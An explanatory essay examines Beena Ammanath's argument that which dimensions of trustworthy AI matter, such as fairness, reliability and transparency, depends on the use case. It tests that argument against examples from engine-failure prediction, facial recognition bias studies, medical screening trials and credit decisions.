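# Beena Ammanath on why AI ethics and risk depend on industry and context

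## What does Beena Ammanath mean when she says AI ethics depends on context?

Beena Ammanath is a computer scientist and business executive who leads the Global Deloitte AI Institute, a group at the consulting firm Deloitte that studies how companies use artificial intelligence. In her main work on AI ethics, *Trustworthy AI* (2022), a guide for business leaders, she argues that the ethical questions an AI system raises depend on what people use it for. A system that predicts when a machine will break down raises different questions from one that sorts job applicants, and she concludes that no single set of rules can work for both.

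Ammanath's view grew out of working in several industries. In *An Outlook on AI Ethics with Beena Ammanath*, a 2021 episode of the podcast Pondering AI, she told Kimberly Nevala that she studied computer science in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when AI was mostly theory because few people had the computing power or data to try it. Her first job was in databases. At the online broker E\*TRADE she set up the company's first business intelligence team, which analysed company data to guide decisions. She also worked at Bank of America, Thomson Reuters and British Telecom, led data science at General Electric, and was chief technology officer for AI at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. According to mediastreet.ie, she joined Deloitte in 2019 and had not always been keen to talk about AI ethics.

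Deloitte's *Beena Ammanath* describes her current job as covering the Global Deloitte AI Institute, the Deloitte AI Academy and the firm's AI Incubator. Another Deloitte profile lists her as also leading the firm's Trustworthy Tech Ethics work. That profile is probably the older one, since it mentions only the first of her two books.

Ammanath connects her argument to her career. In an early 2026 interview on the AI-First Podcast, which the software company Box produces, she recalled that most headlines about AI in the early 2010s concerned bias, meaning systematic error that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. She was working on jet engine failures at the time, and bias seemed irrelevant to that work.

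### The nine dimensions of trust

Ammanath breaks trust in AI into nine dimensions, which she uses to judge whether a system deserves trust, and gives each one a chapter in her book. The definitions below come mainly from her own summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club.

| Dimension | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fair and impartial | The organisation limits bias in the system's results. |
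| Robust and reliable | Results stay accurate and consistent over time and in changed conditions. |
| Transparent | The people affected know that AI is in use, how it reaches results and what its limits are. |
| Explainable | People without technical training can understand how the system works. |
| Secure | Criminals and other bad actors cannot corrupt the system. |
| Safe | The system does no inadvertent physical, financial or emotional harm. |
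| Respectful of privacy | The handling of data fits what people and organisations can validly expect. |
| Accountable | Human beings answer for what the system does, since nobody can punish an equation. |
| Responsible | The organisation has asked whether it should release the system at all. |

One interviewer has counted six dimensions, probably because Deloitte groups them that way. Deloitte (2020) announced a "Trustworthy AI" framework with six dimensions about a year and a half before the book came out. For the book's launch, Deloitte (2022) again listed six, pairing transparent with explainable, safe with secure, and responsible with accountable, which leaves the content much the same.

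Ammanath takes bias seriously, and in her summary she mentions AI that recommended harsher or lighter prison sentences according to a defendant's skin colour. But she objects that discussion of AI ethics tends to focus on bias, as if the most notorious examples represented every use of the technology. In the book, she describes AI as an umbrella term for many kinds of model and many uses, and a worry that applies to one may not apply to another.

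### One detector, two jobs

Ammanath's clearest illustration is a hypothetical AI tool that can recognise people of very different heights, whether they are walking or running and whether their faces are covered or bare. One company uses the tool in a self-driving car to detect and avoid pedestrians. Another uses it at a sports stadium to track how many people visit the concession stands during a game. Ammanath asks how much accuracy matters in each place and leaves the answer to her audience. A pedestrian the car fails to detect may die, whereas missing a person at the stadium only puts the visitor count off by one.

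The software is identical in the two cases, but the use case differs. A use case is one particular job that an AI system does in one particular setting. Ammanath concludes that the use case determines which dimensions matter most, so no single set of rules can work for every scenario. That is a lot to conclude from one example. She conflates three claims, about relevance, acceptable levels and transfer, and the example supports some more strongly than others.

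The example bears most directly on the acceptable level, the amount of error or bias that an organisation decides to accept in a given use case. Reliability matters at the stadium too, because a wildly wrong count is no use to food sellers, but the stadium can tolerate more mistakes than the carmaker can. So the example rules out a single accuracy threshold for all person detectors. It is still compatible with a more general rule, for instance that accuracy must rise with the harm an error could do, which both companies could follow while setting very different thresholds.

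Relevance is a separate question of whether a given dimension matters much in a use case at all. The detector can illustrate this too, though Ammanath does not take the example that far. Suppose it misses people who are four feet tall more often than it misses adults. In the car, this puts children in greater danger, so fairness, the dimension concerned with limiting bias, becomes urgent. At the concession stands, the same flaw makes the stadium undercount its youngest customers, which inconveniences the caterer but is hardly an injustice.

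Ammanath gave her own examples of relevance on the AI-First Podcast. She said that medicine has no place for "black box" algorithms, whose inner workings people cannot follow, but that a maps app recommending a route can use one. This is looser than the position her employer, Deloitte, took in a 2020 announcement, when it gave all participants a right to understand how an AI system makes decisions. Read literally, that would include every driver following directions. Ammanath's version is easier to defend, since a driver with a poor route usually loses a few minutes and a patient with a wrong diagnosis may lose much more. But her examples also show that whether a dimension is relevant is hard to separate from how much failure on it is acceptable. Calling a dimension irrelevant means that any amount of failure on it would be tolerable, which is a strong claim about any system.

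In chapter 11 of the book, *Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Ammanath writes that trust in an AI tool in one use case does not automatically transfer to others. For example, a stadium operator's satisfaction with its person detector is no reason for a carmaker to install it. Her claims about relevance and acceptable levels concern what an organisation should demand of a system, while this one concerns whether anyone has evidence that the system meets those demands. It would hold even if every organisation wanted the same qualities to the same degree, because a test in one set of conditions is only a partial guide to performance in another.

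The book illustrates the problem with a fictional manufacturer, BAM Inc., whose staff appear at the start of many chapters. In *Robust and Reliable*, the company uses an AI system to calibrate its high-precision grinding machines. Plants in Germany and North America make good parts, but two plants in Vietnam with identical machines and the same AI system make poor ones, which customers return. Ammanath then makes the general point that training data are only a proxy for the real world. Because the story is fictional, it cannot show how often such failures happen, but it does show how demanding the claim is, since the company, industry and task stay the same and only the setting changes.

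Ammanath told Nevala that technology companies supply a foundation that other industries build on, and that they have little control over what those industries do with it. She suggested that the companies provide a kind of disclaimer stating what they have tested the technology on, so that anyone considering a new use knows that nobody has fully vetted it for that purpose.

### What stays constant

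Ammanath accepts general principles, although the word "impossible" taken alone suggests otherwise. In chapter 11, she says that discussions and tactics differ by business, function and use case, and that what is relevant to one may be unnecessary to another. But she also says that universal approaches and principles exist, and that a company should combine its practices into one consistent regime for all its AI. The company begins by identifying which dimensions are relevant. So every company starts from the same list of nine, then chooses which ones apply and how much weight to give each.

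Ammanath seems to leave organisations little choice about some dimensions of trustworthy AI. In the chapter *Secure*, she calls security a necessary and pressing issue for all AI systems. In her summary of the book, she says an organisation must always ask whether releasing a system is responsible, and that sometimes it is not. She also calls human accountability a critical part of trustworthy AI, without limiting it to certain uses. She is most willing to let fairness and transparency vary with context.

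This makes her position more moderate than its slogan. She rejects a fixed set of detailed requirements that would bind every system equally, but she told Nevala that broad frameworks, including her own, are good starting points for working out what matters in a particular use. Few people who write AI principles would disagree with that, and the harder disagreements begin when someone has to decide that a dimension does not apply.

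### Industry or use case?

Ammanath sometimes refers to industries and sometimes to use cases, as if the two were interchangeable. On the AI-First Podcast, she said her book describes what trust means in different industries, with completely different "parameters" in each, and moments later said that the parameters depend on the use case. But an industry contains thousands of use cases, and many of them, such as recruitment or invoice processing, also occur in every other industry.

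Ammanath's stories about a fictional manufacturer, BAM Inc., show that a company's industry is not enough to predict which ethical problems a given AI system will raise. The staff of this one company run into most of the nine dimensions. In *Fair and Impartial*, the head of human resources uses a neglected AI system to screen applications for factory jobs, and the operations chief notices that nearly all the people it has flagged are men. In *Transparent*, a plant manager who has had only a three-page memo about a new monitoring system ignores its warning of a catastrophic machine failure. In *Explainable*, the marketing chief cannot account for a marketing tool's poor results, and in *Safe*, engineers have optimised a system only for speed. In *Responsible*, the chief operations officer finds a proposal on a whiteboard to assess customers' personalities from their search and social media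 activity.

She does not always keep to this. In the conversation with Nevala, she said that fairness is unimportant for predicting machine failure on a factory floor but "super important if you are a retailer". This compares a use case with an industry. A retailer forecasting when its freezers will fail has no more reason to worry about bias than the factory does, but a factory should worry about it when screening job applicants. Elsewhere in the conversation, she said more precisely that ethics can differ between use cases even within one company.

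Ammanath still treats industry as a rough guide. According to Chapter 11, standards, laws and operating environments vary between applications, business models and geographies, and many of those laws are specific to an industry. A company that wants American approval for a diagnostic system has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, regardless of how relevant it thinks transparency is. Industry also gives some idea of how serious an error is likely to be. The Deloitte AI Institute therefore tries to collect good practices for banks or pharmaceutical companies as groups. But Ammanath's argument is based on the use case, and it is stronger when she says so.

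### The view from 2021 to 2026

Ammanath's main idea has barely changed in five years. In March 2021, the producers of ML Minutes' *Building Trustworthy AI with Beena Ammanath of Deloitte* (2021) summarized her message as being that trustworthy AI is not a "one size fits all endeavor". A year later, Metacast described its podcast interview, *A Conversation with Beena Ammanath* (2022), as explaining why a single example cannot cover all AI applications. In early 2026, she told Box's interviewer that people wrongly treat trust as one size fits all.

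The technology changed a lot between those dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some months after the book came out, and by Ammanath's account the book became a bestseller only 18 months after publication. In 2023 she said that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had not changed the book's foundations. Her examples from that year support this. *What does fairness in AI mean*, by George Anadiotis in HackerNoon, reports that she still contrasted engine failure with recruitment, and that she added as a rule of thumb that fairness is probably not relevant when the data do not concern people.

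Ammanath's emphasis had changed by 2026. In the book she had described AI as doing only what people design it to do, which fits a system built for one job. On the AI-First Podcast she was talking about models that developers release without testing them in every possible scenario, and about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. More of the conversation is therefore about reliability and transfer. She said that a clinician should not fully trust an agent until its results are consistently reliable, and that an AI error can reach millions of people, while a person's mistake affects a small number.

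She also now urges companies to stop planning AI one use case at a time. She said companies that treat AI as a chance to redesign whole processes are getting further than those that add it piecemeal to expense claims or travel booking. This advice is about business value, and she did not withdraw her view that trust depends on the use. The two are awkward to combine, though, because when a company hands an entire process to a group of agents, it becomes harder to tell where one use case ends and another begins. Ammanath's method requires that boundary to choose which dimensions apply.

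## When does reliability matter more than fairness?

Ammanath's usual examples of AI that raises few questions of fairness come from heavy industry: predicting when a jet engine or a factory machine will fail, and how much power a wind turbine will generate. She told Kate Kaye of the technology news site Protocol that she had worked on engines and turbines herself. She said the concern in such cases is less about fairness than about reliability, safety and security.

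Ammanath's fullest example is the jet engine. A model searches readings from the engine's sensors for patterns that tend to come before a failure. Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* gives pressures, temperatures and speed as typical inputs, and overheating during start-up as one early sign of trouble. Ammanath's team wanted to predict a failure early enough for the manufacturer to send an engineer and for the airline to avoid unplanned downtime and delays. A false alarm in such a system leads to an unnecessary inspection, whereas a missed failure grounds a plane or, in the worst case, endangers the people on it.

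The factory system she described on the AI-First Podcast warned a worker when a machine would overheat and fail within five hours, so that the worker could restart it in time. She says less about the turbines. In general, a forecasting model combines weather forecasts with a turbine's past output, and the operator uses the resulting forecast to decide how much electricity to promise the grid. If it is wrong, the operator may have to buy electricity to cover a shortfall or waste a surplus.

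Fairness ranks low here because bias harms groups of people, and these models assess machines. When a model misjudges an engine, the delay affects whoever is flying that day. Ammanath told Nevala on Pondering AI that robustness, reliability and security are what matter in predicting factory failures. Security matters because anyone who can tamper with the sensor readings can hide a failing part or stop a healthy production line.

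Ammanath (2022) considers a model's performance in operation, as well as in testing, part of its reliability. She describes a robust model as one whose error rate is nearly the same in training, testing and operation. A brittle model loses much of its accuracy after a small change in its surroundings. She imagines a delivery robot whose training data included roads, kerbs and crossings but no railway tracks. The robot classes the tracks, with high confidence, as a new kind of footpath and follows them until a train comes. An engine model could go wrong in a similar way if an airline moved its planes to dusty desert routes that the training data did not cover.

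### The "no human data" test

Ammanath has offered two versions of a test for when fairness is not a concern. She told Protocol that bias is "usually" not an issue where a system uses no human data. In 2023, in George Anadiotis's article for HackerNoon, she added a second condition, that the system should have no direct influence on human behaviour.

The second condition makes the test strict enough to cover systems that use no data about people but still make decisions about them. Suppose a factory assigned night shifts using only its machines' output figures. The looser test would set fairness aside because the data would not concern people, even though the system decided who worked nights.

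Read literally, though, the stricter test also applies to Ammanath's own examples. A factory warning is meant to make a worker restart a machine, and an engineer goes to an airport because of an engine prediction. She clearly thinks fairness is irrelevant to both, so she must mean something narrower by "direct influence", presumably that the system judges people or steers their choices.

Whether reliability matters more than fairness can depend on the task, even within one hospital. Ammanath contrasts diagnosing patients with predicting when an MRI or X-ray machine will fail. Diagnosis uses data about patients, and a model that misses a disease more often in one group leaves that group untreated for longer. The hospital uses the machine predictions only to decide when to call an engineer, and Ammanath says bias matters much less there.

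In *Fair and Impartial*, the recruitment system at Ammanath's fictional manufacturer, BAM Inc., flags almost only men, and the operations chief wonders whether women are not applying. The question is sensible because such a list could come from a biased model or from an applicant pool with few women. The company would have to compare the list with the applications to find out.

The other system, in *Robust and Reliable*, calibrates grinding machines well in Germany and badly in Vietnam. Mariam investigates local processes, staff and management before she realises that the trouble began after the company installed the AI. Ammanath rightly treats this as a problem of reliability. It would also be a problem of fairness if BAM based bonuses on the quality of the parts, because all the errors occur at two plants in Vietnam, whose workers would be paid less as a result.

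### When engine data described pilots

Ammanath's own jet engine project crossed this line by accident. She told Nevala that her team was exploring the sensor data when it noticed that the readings showed how individual pilots flew. The team could tell, for example, whether a pilot was hitting something too hard, causing corrosion that made the engine fail more often. "The company" (she could mean the manufacturer or the airline) wanted to use this in pilots' performance evaluations, on the grounds that they were not following their training.

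The team asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether any guidelines applied, and Ammanath says there were none. The team decided not to share the data, because it had not been collected to judge pilots. Instead, the airline improved its training and made it more like a game. The airline knew what to improve, so the team probably shared the general pattern but withheld individual pilots' records.

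Her recollection that no guidelines existed needs some qualification, because the airline industry already had a worked-out answer to much the same problem. Airlines had been analysing routine flight data for years, and the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) barred the regulator from using data from approved programmes to take enforcement action against airlines or their employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) then set out good practice for airlines, in which analysts work with records that hide the crew's identity. Only a "gatekeeper", usually a captain chosen by the pilots' association, can link a record to a person, and nobody may follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. These documents concern airlines' voluntary programmes, so Ammanath may have been right that nothing covered an engine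 maker that happened to find pilots' habits in maintenance data.

GE Aerospace now sells an app, FlightPulse, that shows pilots data from their own flights. *GE Aerospace's flight data app rapidly expands user base* (Catchpole, 2025) reports that more than 60,000 pilots at 42 airlines use it. Each airline can see only its own data, and the GE executive in charge said pilots have to know that nobody will use the data to punish them. Ammanath's project may have had no connection with the app, but both teams chose to use the data to help pilots improve.

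Ammanath sees the story as one about privacy. She told Nevala that exploring data turns up unexpected correlations, so a company has to consider whether the people concerned know about the new use. The story also complicates her test, because the engine readings looked like data about a machine until someone worked out what they revealed about the pilot. An organisation therefore has to apply the test to everything it could infer from the data, and again whenever someone proposes a new use.

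Fairness would also have mattered if the evaluations had gone ahead. A pilot who often flew planes with older engines or landed at hot, dusty airports might have looked careless next to a colleague with easier routes.

### Unequal service from data about things

A harder objection is that data containing no personal information can still lead to unequal service. If wealthy hospitals logged every minor fault while poorer ones logged only complete breakdowns, the MRI predictor would learn the warning signs mostly from the wealthy hospitals' machines. It would miss more failures at the poorer hospitals, and their patients would wait longer for scans.

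Researchers have documented a similar problem in city repairs. New York's 311 system lets residents report things like damaged trees, and a city that ranks repairs by these reports will serve the people who report most. The gap is hard to measure because problems that nobody reports leave no record. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) gets around this by using duplicate reports. Once one resident has reported a fallen branch, it is known to exist, so how quickly other residents report it shows how readily people in that area complain.

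They applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 from Chicago. On average, the city had already dealt with an incident in Manhattan by the time anyone in another borough would have reported a comparable one. People in the Bronx reported quickly but still waited a long time for repairs, so slow reporting was only part of the problem. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) later used 9.6 million New York reports of many kinds, treating them as biased evidence of real conditions and checking them against government inspections. It found that higher-income neighbourhoods report problems at higher rates, according to the summary in *Scaling the Queue* (2026).

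Ammanath's test works in this case if "human data" includes data that people produce as well as data about them. Residents decided what went into the table of fallen branches, so even the looser version of her test gives the city a reason to check it for bias. A hurried team could easily skip that check because the table looks like information about trees.

Replacing the residents with sensors does not solve the problem. Strotherm and Hammer (2024), in *Fairness-Enhancing Ensemble Classification in Water Distribution Networks*, studied a standard leak detector for water pipes. It predicts the pressure at each sensor from the readings at the others, and raises an alarm when the measured pressure differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold. They tested it on a simulated network called Hanoi, which has 32 junctions and three pressure sensors, and which they divided into three areas.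 For the largest leaks, 15 centimetres across, the detector was right about 88% of the time overall. It detected them 100% of the time in the best-served area but only 64% of the time in the worst-served.

Strotherm and Hammer's small simulation shows that Ammanath's stricter test can fail. The system's inputs are water pressures, and its output is an alarm that alerts the water company and neither judges residents nor steers their choices. It therefore passes on both conditions, yet residents of one area would live with leaks that the company would have found elsewhere. Strotherm and Hammer grouped customers by location, not income, so the result is no evidence that poorer people get worse service. Ammanath offers the test only as a rule of thumb, so one exception does not refute it, but a company relying on it would have no reason to look for exceptions.

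Ammanath could reply that this is a failure of reliability, and her book partly supports that reply. In it, she warns that a model that performs well on average may still make occasional errors with serious consequences, and she recommends auditing data for balance and completeness. A water company that followed this advice and measured accuracy area by area would discover the gap without mentioning fairness.

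If the company cared only about overall accuracy, it could reasonably leave the weak area alone whenever improving it meant more mistakes elsewhere. Fairness gives it a reason to accept those mistakes, because fairness concerns how errors are spread among customers. Strotherm and Hammer propose setting the alarm thresholds with a fairness constraint as well as an accuracy target. So fairness can matter even when every input is a machine reading, as long as different groups of people depend on different machines.

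### Accurate warnings that nobody used

Even where fairness hardly matters, a reliable system can fail if people don't use it. Ammanath recalled on the AI-First Podcast that her team was proud of its factory warning system, which she said was 99.99% accurate, but the workers ignored it. They had run the machines for years and trusted their instincts more than an algorithm. She considers the project a failure at that stage. Use increased after the company began awarding points that workers could exchange for a hat or other company merchandise.

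The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because failures are rare. If a machine fails in one out of every 10,000 five-hour periods, or about once in six years of continuous running, a system that never gave a warning would be right 99.99% of the time. Even if the machine failed every month, that system would be right about 99.3% of the time. A worker needs to know how many of the warnings are correct and how many failures happen without a warning, and a single accuracy figure shows neither. It was reasonable to ignore the warnings if most of them were false alarms.

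Ammanath's fictional example illustrates this better than her anecdote. In *Transparent*, a plant manager at BAM Inc. ignores a warning of catastrophic failure. He has seen the system make some uncannily good predictions, but also report problems that did not exist. Because he has no idea how it works, he cannot tell whether this warning is real. The system's unreliability and its lack of transparency both contribute to his difficulty.

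Hospital research supports the point that accuracy does not guarantee use. Duke University researchers studied efforts to reduce unplanned readmissions at the university's hospital. *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, from the university's Fuqua School of Business, reports that even the most effective tools can fall out of use unless staff repeatedly see their value. Rewards such as points and hats may get people to try a tool, but they do not help a worker recognise a false alarm. If the company rewards workers simply for using the system, it may also teach them to obey warnings that they would have correctly ignored from experience.

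## How much error or bias is acceptable when AI affects people?

Fairness usually matters more when an AI system makes judgements about people. George Anadiotis reports in HackerNoon that Ammanath thinks the stakeholders in each use case have to agree on an acceptable level of error or bias. She gives examples from policing, healthcare and lending, some in much more detail than others.

### Three uses of facial recognition

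Facial recognition software compares a photograph with stored images and gives each pair a similarity score. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the people it is supposed to find.

Ammanath told Protocol that bias is terrible when police use such a system to flag people as criminals, and that "we want it to be absolutely fair". She also described cameras at traffic lights that look for possible victims of human trafficking, and asked whether we would still want to use that system if it was biased but did 60% better than people working alone. She did not answer directly, but called the decision "more nuanced".

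The 60% is best read as hypothetical, since in HackerNoon's version the system might help rescue 50% or 60% more people, or perhaps 30%. The nearest published figures are for Spotlight, a tool that matches faces and other clues in online sex adverts, according to WIRED's *How Facial Recognition Is Fighting Child Sex Trafficking*. These figures measure time saved, not how many more victims were found. Runyon (2025) reports in *AI puts Spotlight on victim identification* that investigators who use the tool daily say they save 60% of their time. Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition technology accelerates trafficking investigations* relays Amazon's claim that its software sped up investigations by 65% at Thorn, the non-profit that created Spotlight.

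Ammanath's third use is in private industry, where a camera monitors factory workers' faces for signs of drowsiness. The system does not need to identify anyone. A false alarm means an unnecessary break, but a worker could lose a hand if the system misses the signs. The software could still be biased if it mistook some people's eye shape for half-closed eyes. That would be an irritation if the alarm only prompted a break, but unfair if the employer used a record of alarms to decide promotions.

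### How many matches would be false?

Ammanath gives no error rates for these uses, so these numbers are only an illustration. If a camera scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on its watchlist, it might correctly match 80% of those 10 and wrongly match 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 8 true matches and about 100 false ones, so only about 7% of the alerts are right.

If the list contains criminal suspects, each false match exposes an innocent person to a police stop or worse. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe how police cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a London anti-knife-crime activist. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

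If the list contains trafficking victims, HackerNoon suggests that a false match wastes investigators' time and may upset a family. That could understate the harm, because officers who wrongly think they have found a victim may treat whoever is with that person as a trafficker. Still, the benefit is easier to see. If investigators would find 5 of the 10 victims without the camera, the camera's 8 would be 60% more, which is Ammanath's figure. Each of the 3 extra rescues would come with about 33 false matches. Many people would accept that if a false match led to a discreet check, but fewer would if officers surrounded a car. The acceptable level of error therefore depends on both the purpose of the search and what happens after a match.

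An average can also hide bias. If the crowd consists of two equal groups with false match rates of 0.05% and 0.15%, the overall rate is still 0.1%, but the first group gets about 25 false matches and the second about 75. If the camera finds 4 people on the list in each group, an alert is right about one time in 7 for the first group and one time in 20 for the second. An officer who trusted both kinds of alert equally would wrongly suspect about three times as many people in the second group.

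The 0.1% rate is realistic for older software. Computer Weekly reports that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested earlier versions of NeoFace, a face recognition system for live cameras, and found an average of one false match per 1,000 people. A later version wrongly matched one person in 6,000 at one setting, with a list of 10,000 faces. That rate would cut the 100 false matches in the illustration to about 17. A police trial in Western Australia had an even lower error rate, with nine wrong alerts from 1.38 million scanned faces, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face recognition.

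### What an official test found

The bias in the illustration is mild compared with what the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) found in software made by Cognitec. British police use the software to search the Police National Database for matches to suspects' photographs. The laboratory searched about 180,000 custody images for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras. To measure false matches, it removed each volunteer's own image from the database, so any match had to be wrong.

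| Group | False matches at 0.80 | Missed at 0.80 | False matches at 0.90 | Missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 1.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 13.1% |

At the looser threshold, 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men. These are rates per search of a large database, so they can't be compared with a live camera's rate per passer-by. The person at risk also differs, because a false match does no direct harm to the person in the submitted photograph but can make a suspect of someone whose custody image the search returns, usually a person from the same demographic group.

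The stricter threshold, 0.90, eliminated false matches for every group but made missed matches more unequal between groups. Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the police are looking for. In a search for suspects, innocent people most need protection, and the stricter threshold protects them in every group. In a search for trafficking victims, Black victims would be about six times as likely as Asian victims to go unrecognised at the same threshold. These figures strongly support Ammanath's view that one rule cannot fit both uses. They also show that fairness still matters in the trafficking case, where she is more willing to compromise, because a tool that rescued 60% more people overall might find hardly any more from one group.

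A sensible test for a biased rescue tool would be whether each group does better with it than without it. If every group does better, refusing to use the tool would leave some victims undiscovered and help no one, although the group that benefits least would still have reason to complain.

One organization will often use facial recognition both for law enforcement and to look for trafficking victims, though Ammanath told Protocol that different companies probably do the two. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page lists both finding wanted criminals and safeguarding vulnerable people among the force's uses. A single force may therefore need different thresholds for different watchlists.

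### Can police use require zero bias?

Ammanath's demand for absolute fairness in policing is hard to reconcile with her view that a completely unbiased AI system is practically impossible. According to HackerNoon, she says this is because a system reflects the bias in its training data. Taken literally, the two statements mean that police should never use facial recognition to identify suspects. Ammanath does not draw that conclusion, though some people would welcome it.

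When Ammanath said "we want it", she may have meant only that absolute fairness is something to hope for. On that reading, her distinction between policing and trafficking would mean almost nothing, because a police force could share that hope and keep using a badly biased system.

A more useful reading would allow police to use a system if a good test finds no bias that matters. The National Physical Laboratory takes roughly this approach, calling a system equitable if groups get the same results, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they are inconsequential for the people concerned. The last criterion is close to Ammanath's argument, since the same difference may be trivial in one use and serious in another.

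Some software can pass such a test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) assessed the intended replacement for the police software using the same set of images. Across a range of thresholds, the software identified every volunteer correctly and produced no false matches. At one very strict threshold outside that range, it missed 7.5% of Black volunteers and 2.6% of Asian volunteers.

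A perfect score does not prove that the system is free of bias, because a small test can easily miss a rare error. If one search in 10,000 gave a false match, a test of 4,000 searches would probably find none. Police ran more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. At the same rate, that many searches could produce 50 false matches. A small test can also fail to show that a real difference between groups is statistically significant. In the Cognitec test, a threshold of 0.85 gave false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white people, yet the NPL considered the differences too small to be significant. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that accuracy is much lower on surveillance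 images, and that errors there seem to be much more common for some groups.

Ammanath's contrast best fits a rule that police should not trade fairness for results. If they know that a system is biased, they must fix it or stop using it, even if they identify fewer suspects. This rule is demanding but possible to follow, and British police have broken it. When a system is used to identify trafficking victims, Ammanath allows the benefit to be weighed against the bias.

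Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the national system was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches must have been false, and the percentages do not show how many were useful. But the complaint had some basis, because even on the volunteers' good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct identifications from 99.0% to 91.9%. The loss is likely to be greater on poor photographs.

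Facial recognition would not be absolutely fair even if the software made errors at the same rate for everyone. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) points out that anyone in a police database can become a false match, and that heavier policing puts more people from some groups into it. Police often keep mugshots even after a case collapses or ends in acquittal. Members of heavily policed groups could therefore face more false matches.

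The Home Office, which oversees policing, told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. That safeguard works only if officers understand how much a match proves. Inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes a similar failure in Florida, where police treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

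### Treatment advice, hospital beds and medical agents

Ammanath's healthcare examples include AI that advises on treatment and AI that allocates hospital beds. Bad treatment advice can injure a patient directly, but a doctor who knows the patient might notice it. Allocating beds helps a hospital run smoothly, as does predicting when an MRI machine will fail, but when beds are scarce, giving one to a patient keeps another waiting. If a hospital trained the system on past admissions, and its doctors used to send some groups of patients home too early, the system would underestimate how much those patients needed beds. No single decision would look wrong, so the hospital would have to compare decisions across groups to discover the bias.

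Ammanath asks even more of medical agents, which she wants to be "100% reliable and transparent" before clinicians fully trust them. When the host of the AI-First Podcast asked whether people expect the same of their doctor, she said they do not, but they expect technology to be perfect. She added that a patient can at least go back to a doctor and ask questions.

Requiring AI to be 100% reliable would rule out systems that help patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the scans without it, and they raised no more false alarms. The AI-supported readings still missed 195 of every 1,000 cancers, but that was 67 fewer than the readings without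 AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

The trial does not refute Ammanath's view of agents, because radiologists were still reading the scans. A clinician can benefit from a tool without fully trusting it. Her standard makes more sense as a condition for letting an agent act alone, but even then it would be better to compare the agent with the care patients would otherwise get. She told the podcast that AI could help people who wait a long time to see a specialist. For some of them, the alternative to an imperfect agent may be waiting months for a diagnosis.

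She replies that AI errors spread further than human ones, so there are far more of them to correct. But a system that misses fewer cancers per thousand than radiologists do also misses fewer per million, so scale alone does not make AI worse. Her argument is stronger for errors that happen together. Two radiologists have different blind spots, so one can catch what the other misses. If every clinic uses the same software, they all share its blind spots, and a faulty update could give them a new one overnight. This is a good reason for hospitals to keep checking results after a successful trial, but not to delay using the software until it is perfect.

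Combining agents makes reliability harder to achieve. Ammanath imagines one agent reading a scan, another checking for drug interactions and a third considering the patient's existing conditions, and asks how a hospital could explain their joint conclusion to the US Food and Drug Administration. If each agent was right 95% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right only about 86% of the time.

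### Refused credit and black boxes

Ammanath's finance examples are much less detailed than her others, even though she once worked at Bank of America. In her summary of the book, she imagines a mortgage applicant who gets a lower score because of racial or ethnic heritage. Her other example is a customer whose credit card application fails. She stresses fairness and transparency in lending, but does not work out how much error a lender could accept.

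That would be difficult to work out, because a lender sees only some of its mistakes. It loses money when someone it approved defaults, but it usually never finds out when someone it refused would have repaid. A model could therefore look accurate in the lender's records while turning away many reliable borrowers from one group.

US law already sets a minimum for transparency. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender can use a complicated model, but it must be able to identify what counted against the applicant. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Financial Services Industry* (2026), based on a survey of 573 business and IT leaders, also lists credit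 decisions among the uses that must meet strict requirements for explainability.

These reasons help an applicant correct a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, but they are less useful for detecting bias. "Income too low" may be an accurate reason for each refusal even if the lender's model requires a higher income from some groups than from others. Only comparing many applicants would show that, so a lender needs to test for fairness even if it explains every decision.

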